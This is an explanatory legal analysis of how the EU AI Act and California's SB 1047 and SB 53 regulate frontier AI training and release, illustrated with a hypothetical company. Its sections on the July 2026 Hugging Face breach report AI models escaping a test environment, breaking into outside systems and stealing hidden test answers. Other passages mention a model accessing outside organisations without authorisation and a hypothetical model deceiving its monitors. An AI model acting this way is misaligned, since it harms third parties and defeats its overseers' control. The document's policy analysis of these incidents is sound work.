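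One objection to this reading is that the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Another is that the Act excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks the research exemption is narrow and would not cover work on the next commercial product, and draws a parallel with EU chemicals law, which treats scientific research and product-oriented research differently. That seems right for a company that uses one model to build another for sale. The objection about internal processes is harder to dismiss. The argument is also weaker if all the engineers work in California, because the use would not be in the Union. Even on Pistillo's reading, research and testing before internal use arguably fall outside the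 Act.

### The Hugging Face breach

The question became practical in July 2026, when two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure environment during a test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to The Next Web, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's hidden answers. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that they reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face alerted the authorities before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI.

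If testing before release is exempt, the AI Act may not have applied to exactly the kind of incident that its rules on systemic risk concern. The New York Times reached roughly this conclusion on 27 September. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the breach fell into "a murky area for enforcement" because the Act generally exempts such testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October.

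OpenAI's position is weaker than the general rule suggests if either model was already on sale in Europe. The Next Web calls Sol a flagship, which hints that it was a product, although the version under test may have differed from the one customers used. On the Commission's reading, a model stays the same model throughout its lifecycle, so a provider could not escape Article 55 by returning a released model to a test environment. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Such a notification makes it harder to argue that the Act was irrelevant, although a company can report an incident out of caution without conceding that it had to.

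Another possible argument is that the exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that this was such a test because Hugging Face's servers were real. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and an escape from a closed test doesn't fit that meaning well. The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of this.

Even if the Act applied, it gave the Commission no opportunity to stop the test beforehand. OpenAI would have had to assess the risk, secure the model and report the incident, and the Commission could have asked questions afterwards.

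### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has so far relied on requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, following hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler notes that around the same time the Office opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

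In October the Commission demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. This matches the Commission's announced approach of trying informal contact first and making formal requests if that fails.

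In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's newsletter. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By 6 December it was "currently assessing" the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

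At that point there was still no sign of a fine, a restriction or a recall. The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 either, which must come before it can request safeguards. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), however, describes the EU as insisting that the Act is powerful enough because companies face huge fines or even bans.

Critics have pressed the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation behind a letter calling for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he would like. But Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Bertuzzi's article against setting priorities based on headlines, since the Act also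 protects fundamental rights. Any strong measure against an American company would risk a dispute with the US government, which had already reacted angrily to EU fines under other digital laws.

Officials were reportedly still assessing replies 104 days after the first formal requests, longer than the 100 days the example company takes to train its model. A new regulator may get faster with practice, and officials could move more quickly against an obvious danger, but a case that went through questions, an evaluation and a request for safeguards would probably outlast the training run.

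According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg has reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales if it finds a breach.

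## Duties before training in California's vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047 came closest of the four measures to regulating the decision to train a model. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its early versions prohibited developers from starting a training run that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but left each developer to judge that risk. By the time the legislature passed the bill in August, amendments had deleted this prohibition and moved some of the remaining duties from before training to before release.

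### The versions of early 2024

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill's 20 March 2024 version required developers to decide before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination". Such a determination meant that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

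The bill defined a hazardous capability as one that would make certain disasters much easier to cause. These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of comparable severity.

A developer that reached a positive determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury, explain its reasons and send the certificate to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener pointed out in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that perjury means intentionally lying to the government, so an honest misjudgement would not have been a crime. A developer that made such a mistake could still comply if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the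 model until it had met the bill's other duties. The example company finishes training on 8 June 2027, so it would have had until 8 July to report a mistake.

Few companies at the frontier could have relied on a positive determination, because the bill's clearest path to one required forecasting that a model would perform worse, on every relevant benchmark, than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A company trying to build the best model on the market could hardly have made that forecast.

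A developer without a positive determination could still train its model, but it first had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, write a safety protocol and give the Division a copy. It also had to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This was the closest any of the four measures came to a rule against training. However, the developer assessed that risk itself and did not need the Division to agree with the result.

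The Division's influence would have come from its guidance. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to implement all relevant guidance from the Division before training, and their protocols to meet any further criteria the Division set. The Division could therefore have imposed conditions on every large training run, but it would have had no say over any particular run. Its other tasks included reviewing developers' annual certificates, charging fees and advising the Attorney General, California's chief law officer, on possible violations.

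The April version also made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce still called it a catch-22, arguing that a developer would need to train a model to learn whether the model qualified, but could not train it before knowing. The Chamber was right that a developer can't test an untrained model, but it overstated the problem, since a developer could skip the exemption and train under the safeguards.

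### The amendments of June and August

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing the exemption, partly because of the Chamber's argument. The committee also saw little sense in exempting some of the largest models from a bill that treated size as a sign of risk. Without the exemption, every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks.

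The committee's marked-up text also deleted the duty to refrain from training. The committee gave no reason for this, but it explained that it was replacing a similar duty to "refrain" from risky releases with a plain prohibition because "refrain" arguably meant that developers only had to try.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before releasing a model. That would have been a form of permission, though from an auditor rather than an official. The final bill instead required yearly audits, which a developer did not have to pass before release.

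Another June change narrowed the bill's scope. Earlier versions covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Mowshowitz noted that the new definition dropped the performance test and covered only models that exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing power.

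Wiener made the last major concessions in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, attributed them to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers, who release their models' weights. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which some of these groups had considered excessive bureaucracy, and the penalty of perjury. Developers would instead send signed statements of compliance to the Attorney General.

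Two other August changes affected what a developer had to know before training. The first lowered the standard for its protocol from "reasonable assurance" of safety to reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The second moved the deadline for recording specific tests from before training to before release, though developers still had to describe a testing procedure before training. Calvin said the reason was that testing is iterative, so a developer may not know at the outset which tests it will need.

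Anthropic asked for some of these changes. The think tank Brookings credits Anthropic with the most significant one, which Brookings describes as letting the Attorney General sue only after a critical harm had occurred or become imminent. The final text applies roughly that limit to civil penalties, but it lets the Attorney General seek a court order for any violation.

The April version allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat. According to Calvin, the August text relied on ordinary California law, under which a court can issue an injunction against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. The amendments made it harder to fine a careless developer, but they may have made it slightly easier for a court to stop one.

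After the amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, Fortune (2024) reported. The company remained worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements.

### What had to be in place before training

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to do several things before starting to train a covered model.

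SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections suited to the model's risks, including attacks by sophisticated, well-funded groups, before training began. Developers would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

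The most demanding duty was to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to describe how the developer would test for that risk, including the risk from later modifications, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

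The bill would have required the developer to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General. The developer could have redacted trade secrets, confidential information and anything that might endanger public safety, but would have had to show the Attorney General the full version on request. The law firm Pillsbury also interpreted the bill as requiring developers to publish the protocol and send the copy before training.

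"Critical harm" replaced the earlier list of hazardous capabilities but covered similar disasters. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a model that repeated a public web page.

### The ban on use and release

The bill gave developers further duties before they released a model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. They had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited release and use.

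This ban did not cover training. The bill expressly exempted use of the model for its own training and reasonable evaluation, so a developer could finish training a dangerous model and study it, as long as the developer did not use it for other purposes or release it.

The ban covered use inside the company. If the example company's engineers began writing commercial software with the finished model in June, the bill would have applied three months before any customer had access. Lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers such use. The exemption covered only training and evaluating "the covered model", so as worded it did not cover using one model to help build the next.

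The other duties would have put some indirect limits on training. A developer would have had to follow its protocol as written, so if the protocol called for a shutdown when tests showed a particular ability, training past that point would have broken the law. Reasonable care could also have required the developer to slow down or pause. But a court would have had to infer that from a general standard, because the bill no longer explicitly prohibited starting a dangerous run.

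### Lawsuits instead of approval

SB 1047 would not have been a licensing scheme, because its final text did not require an official to approve a training run, the protocol or a release. A developer that had met the requirements could have started training on the day it sent its protocol to the Attorney General, who would have had no power to reject it.

The misconception that SB 1047 required licences was common enough that the Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". Wiener repeated in a July letter (Wiener, 2024) that developers would not need a licence or the government's permission to train or release a model. He had written in May that he had rejected a licence for releasing frontier models, and according to Transformer's *Wiener*, he also turned down proposals for a licence to train them.

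In his May letter, Wiener went too far in the other direction when he assured developers that the bill did not ban training any model. At that point, the bill still required developers to refrain from risky training runs. Developers applied this rule themselves, so it was not a licensing rule, but a company that ignored an obvious danger would have broken it.

The Board of Frontier Models, which the final bill would have created, would have had no role in individual training runs either. Its nine members were to include experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and people from industry and the open-source community. The board would have approved rules and guidance that the Government Operations Agency drafted on compute thresholds, audits and preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have had to consider the agency's guidance, whereas the spring versions of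 the bill would have required them to implement the Division's.

The Attorney General could enforce the bill by suing a developer that had misjudged the risks or neglected its duties. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Under the bill, these factors were relevant but not conclusive.

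Most such suits would probably have come after an incident. The bill allowed civil penalties against developers for unsafe conduct only when a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. The Attorney General could also seek damages.

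Under SB 1047, a court could have issued an injunction before any critical harm occurred. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gave the example of a court ordering a developer to fix a serious vulnerability. In principle, the Attorney General could also have asked a judge to halt a training run if the developer had no means of shutting it down. That is more than the European Commission can do before a run starts, but the Attorney General would have needed to know about the breach and prove it in court. The bill's whistleblower protections might have helped the Attorney General learn of a breach.

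### The example company on 1 March 2027

SB 1047 would almost certainly have covered the example company's training run, which uses 3×10^26 FLOP. The bill's original compute threshold was 10^26 FLOP. The Government Operations Agency was due to revise that threshold by 1 January 2027, but the example assumes it stayed the same, as it would have if the agency had missed the deadline.

Running the company's 70,000 chips for 100 days takes 168 million chip-hours. At an assumed cloud price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing power would cost $336 million. The price would have to fall below about 60 cents for the total to drop under the bill's inflation-adjusted $100 million threshold.

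| What had to exist by 1 March 2027 | Who could have seen it by then |
|---|---|
| Protections against theft and misuse | The company |
| The means to carry out a full shutdown | The company |
| The full safety and security protocol | The company, and the Attorney General on request |
| A redacted copy of the protocol | The public and the Attorney General |
| Senior staff responsible for compliance | The company |
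| If the company rented its chips: a record of its identity and purpose | The cloud provider, and the Attorney General on request |

The company could have published the protocol on 28 February and started training the next morning. The bill had no waiting period, and the Attorney General did not have to read or respond to the protocol.

The protocol also did not have to give the training run's size or start date. California would have received a safety plan without a figure for the company's compute. The European Commission would have received that figure, but no safety plan.

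The company would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing the model or using it commercially in-house. If its engineers started using the model commercially on 15 June, the statement would have been due by 15 July, almost seven weeks before a public release on 1 September. If they waited for the release, it would have been due by 1 October. The statement would have had to assess the critical harms the model could cause, so the state would have received findings about the model itself only after the company had begun to use or release it.

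If the company had neglected its duties and someone had died as a result, the maximum civil penalty for a first violation would have been about $34 million, in addition to any damages.

### The votes and the divided industry

The bill passed by wide margins. The Senate first approved it in the spring, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day, by 29 to 9. The last two counts come from Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. An encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, instead gives 48 to 16 and 30 to 9, perhaps because members added or changed their votes after the first count.

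Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed it. Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

### Newsom's veto message

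Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might need to act without Congress, but he argued that this bill was the wrong approach. He did not claim that the bill required the state's permission to train.

Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was that the bill used size and cost to measure danger. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also warned that the bill might limit useful innovation.

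Second, he argued that the bill took no account of how people use a model. Its requirements did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and in his view they imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and to adapt as the technology changed. He pointed to the risk analyses that California agencies were doing and to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing.

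Senator Scott Wiener replied in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, but did not address the argument about use. He complained that the veto message faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed Newsom's input while there was still time to amend the bill.

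The evidence gives Newsom's objection some support. The Assembly committee had admitted that models of 10^26 FLOP might prove "completely harmless", or that smaller ones might one day be capable of critical harm. No model of that size existed when the committee wrote, so nobody could have derived the threshold from observed harm. The committee's answer was to let officials revise the threshold every year, which also provides some of the adaptability Newsom wanted.

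The argument for regulating models by their use is weaker. It suits a model that screens job applicants, where the harm depends on the task. But SB 1047 was concerned with general-purpose models that could help someone build a weapon, and the same model can answer questions from both customers and terrorists. In a reply to the veto, Mowshowitz added that once a developer has released a model's weights, it has no control over what people do with them.

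The sponsors chose the size and cost threshold partly to spare small companies. In his May letter, Wiener wrote that the bill's requirements would not apply to the vast majority of startups because they were not training such expensive models from scratch. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, defended the threshold for the same reason. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, but it doesn't show that their models are safe.

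Amendments had made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's criticism. The performance test that legislators dropped in June would have covered some smaller models that matched the largest ones of 2024. The fixed cost test that replaced it would also have excluded more large models as computing became cheaper. On the chips in the example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, so the bill would not have covered it once the price fell below about $1.78 per chip-hour. State officials could revise the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. Opponents had argued in June, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), that because compute costs fall quickly, a competitor might train an equivalent model six months later and face no regulation.

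These arguments support repairing the definition, for instance by restoring the performance test or letting officials designate dangerous smaller models, as the European Commission can, but they are not good reasons to leave the largest models without any rules. A broader bill would also have placed duties on more of the companies whose innovation Newsom wanted to protect. Mowshowitz doubted that Newsom would have signed one, and suspected that industry lobbying or his political ambitions better explained the veto. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

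## Publication at release under California's SB 53

Under SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, starting a large training run changes a company's legal status but does not require a report to the state. The example company becomes a large frontier developer on 1 March 2027, unless an earlier model had already made it one.

The Act addresses "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's copy defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

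### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The Act gives no grace period, so the example company should have a framework online when training starts. Its lawyers might argue that it has another month, until the new model passes 10^26 FLOP on 3 April, because the framework must apply to the company's "frontier models", which the Act defines as models already trained with more than that amount. A company with an earlier model of that size can't use this argument, but it also needn't write anything new, because its existing framework covers the next model too.

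The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The list does not include the decision to start or continue a training run.

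For each subject, the Act requires a description but sets no minimum standard. For example, a company must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but the Act doesn't specify how many it must hire or what access they must have.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The example company could therefore relax its framework on 25 August, release the model on 1 September and publish the change as late as 24 September. The Act doesn't settle which version binds the company in the meantime. A court might well hold it to the published version, since a duty to publish achieves little if the company can follow an unpublished one.

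### The first documents about the new model

A developer must publish a transparency report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card, the technical report developers commonly issue with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains this information.

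The example company could publish its report on the morning of 1 September and give customers access at the same moment. It could let outside experts test the model in July without publishing anything, because the Act does not count access mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. It could also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but would generally have to describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

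A substantially modified version of a model needs a new report. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial, so the company has a large say in when this duty applies.

The state may receive information about the risks of a model's internal use before the model is released. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and sends to the office in writing.

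The choice of schedule could delay a summary by about two months. Suppose the example company's engineers start using the finished model on 15 June. If the company reports at the end of each calendar quarter, its first summary covering that use could arrive on 30 June. If it counts three-month periods from 1 March, the summary would be due on 1 September, the day of release. Either way, the public would not see it, because the Act exempts these summaries from California's public records law.

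| Document | When it is due | Who receives it | Date for the example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | While the company is a large frontier developer | The public | 1 March 2027, or 3 April on the narrower reading |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Between June and September, depending on the schedule |
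| Transparency report | Before or at deployment | The public | 1 September 2027 |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Only if an incident occurs |

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The state could learn about the model during training if the company had to report an incident. If the example company discovered on 10 April that its half-trained model had deceived its monitors in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, it would have until 25 April to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The duty to report would not apply if the company had set up a test to provoke that behaviour. On a literal reading, it also would not apply to the same discovery in March, because the model would not yet have passed 10^26 FLOP.

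The other reportable incidents require actual harm. They are catastrophic harm, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury. If thieves copied the example company's weights in May and nobody got hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under SB 53, even though it could no longer control who used the model.

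Employees may also provide early information. The Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. They could do so during a training run, before the company's next report. Engineers in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

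### How a promise becomes binding

SB 53's main legal innovation is to make large developers liable for breaking their own safety frameworks. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Breaking a framework now carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents and materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation, even if it turns out to be wrong.

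The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to it.

A $1 million fine is 0.05 per cent of the example company's yearly revenue and about 0.3 per cent of the $336 million its training run might cost in computing power. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. The company's maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be about $60 million. Because California's fine is much smaller, damage to the company's reputation may well be the stronger deterrent there.

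What the Attorney General can enforce depends on what the company has written in its framework. A company might, for example, promise to pause training if a partly trained model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If tests then reveal that ability and the company keeps training, it has broken the law. California could then enforce that limit on training, even though no official had the power to impose it.

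Suppose a company's framework states that it will release a model unless it considers a catastrophe more likely than not. Most people would find that tolerance for risk appalling, but the company could comply with SB 53 by publishing the threshold and applying it honestly. The Attorney General could not reject the framework or demand a lower threshold. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no Californian law sets a substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

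The Act may also discourage specific commitments. A company that commits to running a particular test by a particular date risks a penalty if it misses the date, while it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider the results carefully". The Attorney General could argue that such vague wording fails the publication duty because it doesn't describe the company's approach, but that would be difficult to establish under a law with so few minimum requirements.

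### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over unclear wording arose within weeks of the Act taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, describes it as the company's most capable model for agentic coding tasks. It was also the first model that OpenAI classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity.

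Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The framework required models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group argued that OpenAI had released such a model without them.

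OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures.

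Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. If a developer can settle what its framework means in the same document that announces a release, the framework does little to constrain that release. But a penalty would require a court to find that OpenAI had broken its framework, and an honest disagreement over ambiguous wording would make that finding harder. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there was no public sign of a penalty by early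 December 2026.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

### The case for transparency first

The minimal requirements were deliberate. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto published its findings in June 2025, and the next month Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to reflect them. His office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would build on the group's principle of "trust, but verify". An analysis for the California State Assembly described the result as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

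*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with measures that produce evidence, because legislators who act early may impose useless rules, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and the report cites a 2024 index on which they scored an average of only 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks.

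The group also favors publication because tobacco and oil companies had evidence about the harm their products caused and misrepresented it while governments were deciding what to do. The report concludes that the public should not have to rely on a company's private research, though it doesn't accuse AI companies of the same motives. Publication also lets journalists and academics look for problems that an understaffed agency might miss. It should take little extra work, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

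The Act's findings adopt much of this reasoning. They add that public safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", although the Act, unlike SB 1047, does not make due care a general duty.

Critics reply that disclosure alone can't stop a dangerous project. Bommasani and colleagues partly agree, and write that transparency is often insufficient without a way to verify what companies disclose. They also discuss the charge of "transparency washing", the pursuit of disclosure without any real change. In response, they propose making information public so that more people can act on it, and planning in advance how officials will use it.

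That answers the worry that nobody will read the reports, but it doesn't help if a report arrives too late. Suppose the example company's model were already dangerous in June. A report published on 1 September could improve the rules for the next model, but this one would already have been inside the company all summer. The expert group itself noted that biosecurity rules cover laboratory research whether or not anyone releases the results, and that AI models could be hard to control during training.

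California could also have asked developers to report the size of a training run before starting it, since the expert group accepted that they can estimate compute in advance. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year and favour ones that let companies know before training whether the law covers them. But the law does not require companies to share that knowledge.

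The Act is also weak on verification. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting the Act into practice, Ziosi (2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act provides no systematic way to check those claims, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text supports the objection, since it requires no audits and gives no agency the power to inspect models.

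*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the tech industry. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

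The best defence of SB 53 is that it was meant as a beginning. AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This defence depends on the state's willingness to act on what it learns.

### After the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, showed the limits of SB 53's incident rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That conclusion is understandable given the law's wording, since there were no reports of deaths or injuries, and a model's escape from a test counts only if it involved deceiving the developer and materially increased catastrophic risk.

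The expert group had recommended starting with narrow reporting criteria, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and reviewing the criteria regularly to widen them where necessary. But a rule that does not cover an autonomous attack on another company's live systems is too narrow even for a first version.

Wiener told Pho that the state should have kept to his original bill, SB 1047. The duties that bill imposed before training might have helped, but its ban on using dangerous models exempted "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI could therefore have argued that the test was lawful, and a court would have had to decide whether a test in an insecure environment was reasonable.

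California turned to other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November, Bonta sued. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

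The complaint alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping the test environment. It also accuses the company of deliberately removing safeguards during experiments while assuring the public that the experiments were under strict control. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, an injunction could restrict how OpenAI tests models before release, which no SB 53 penalty can do.

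The lawsuit also shows how hard it is for officials to learn what happened inside a company. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

Newsom has since considered measures beyond disclosure. In an executive order of 18 September 2026, he asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside AI companies, emergency shutdown mechanisms and broader incident reporting, Moses reports. The recommendations were due on 16 November. Around the start of December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

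## Company registration under New York's RAISE Act

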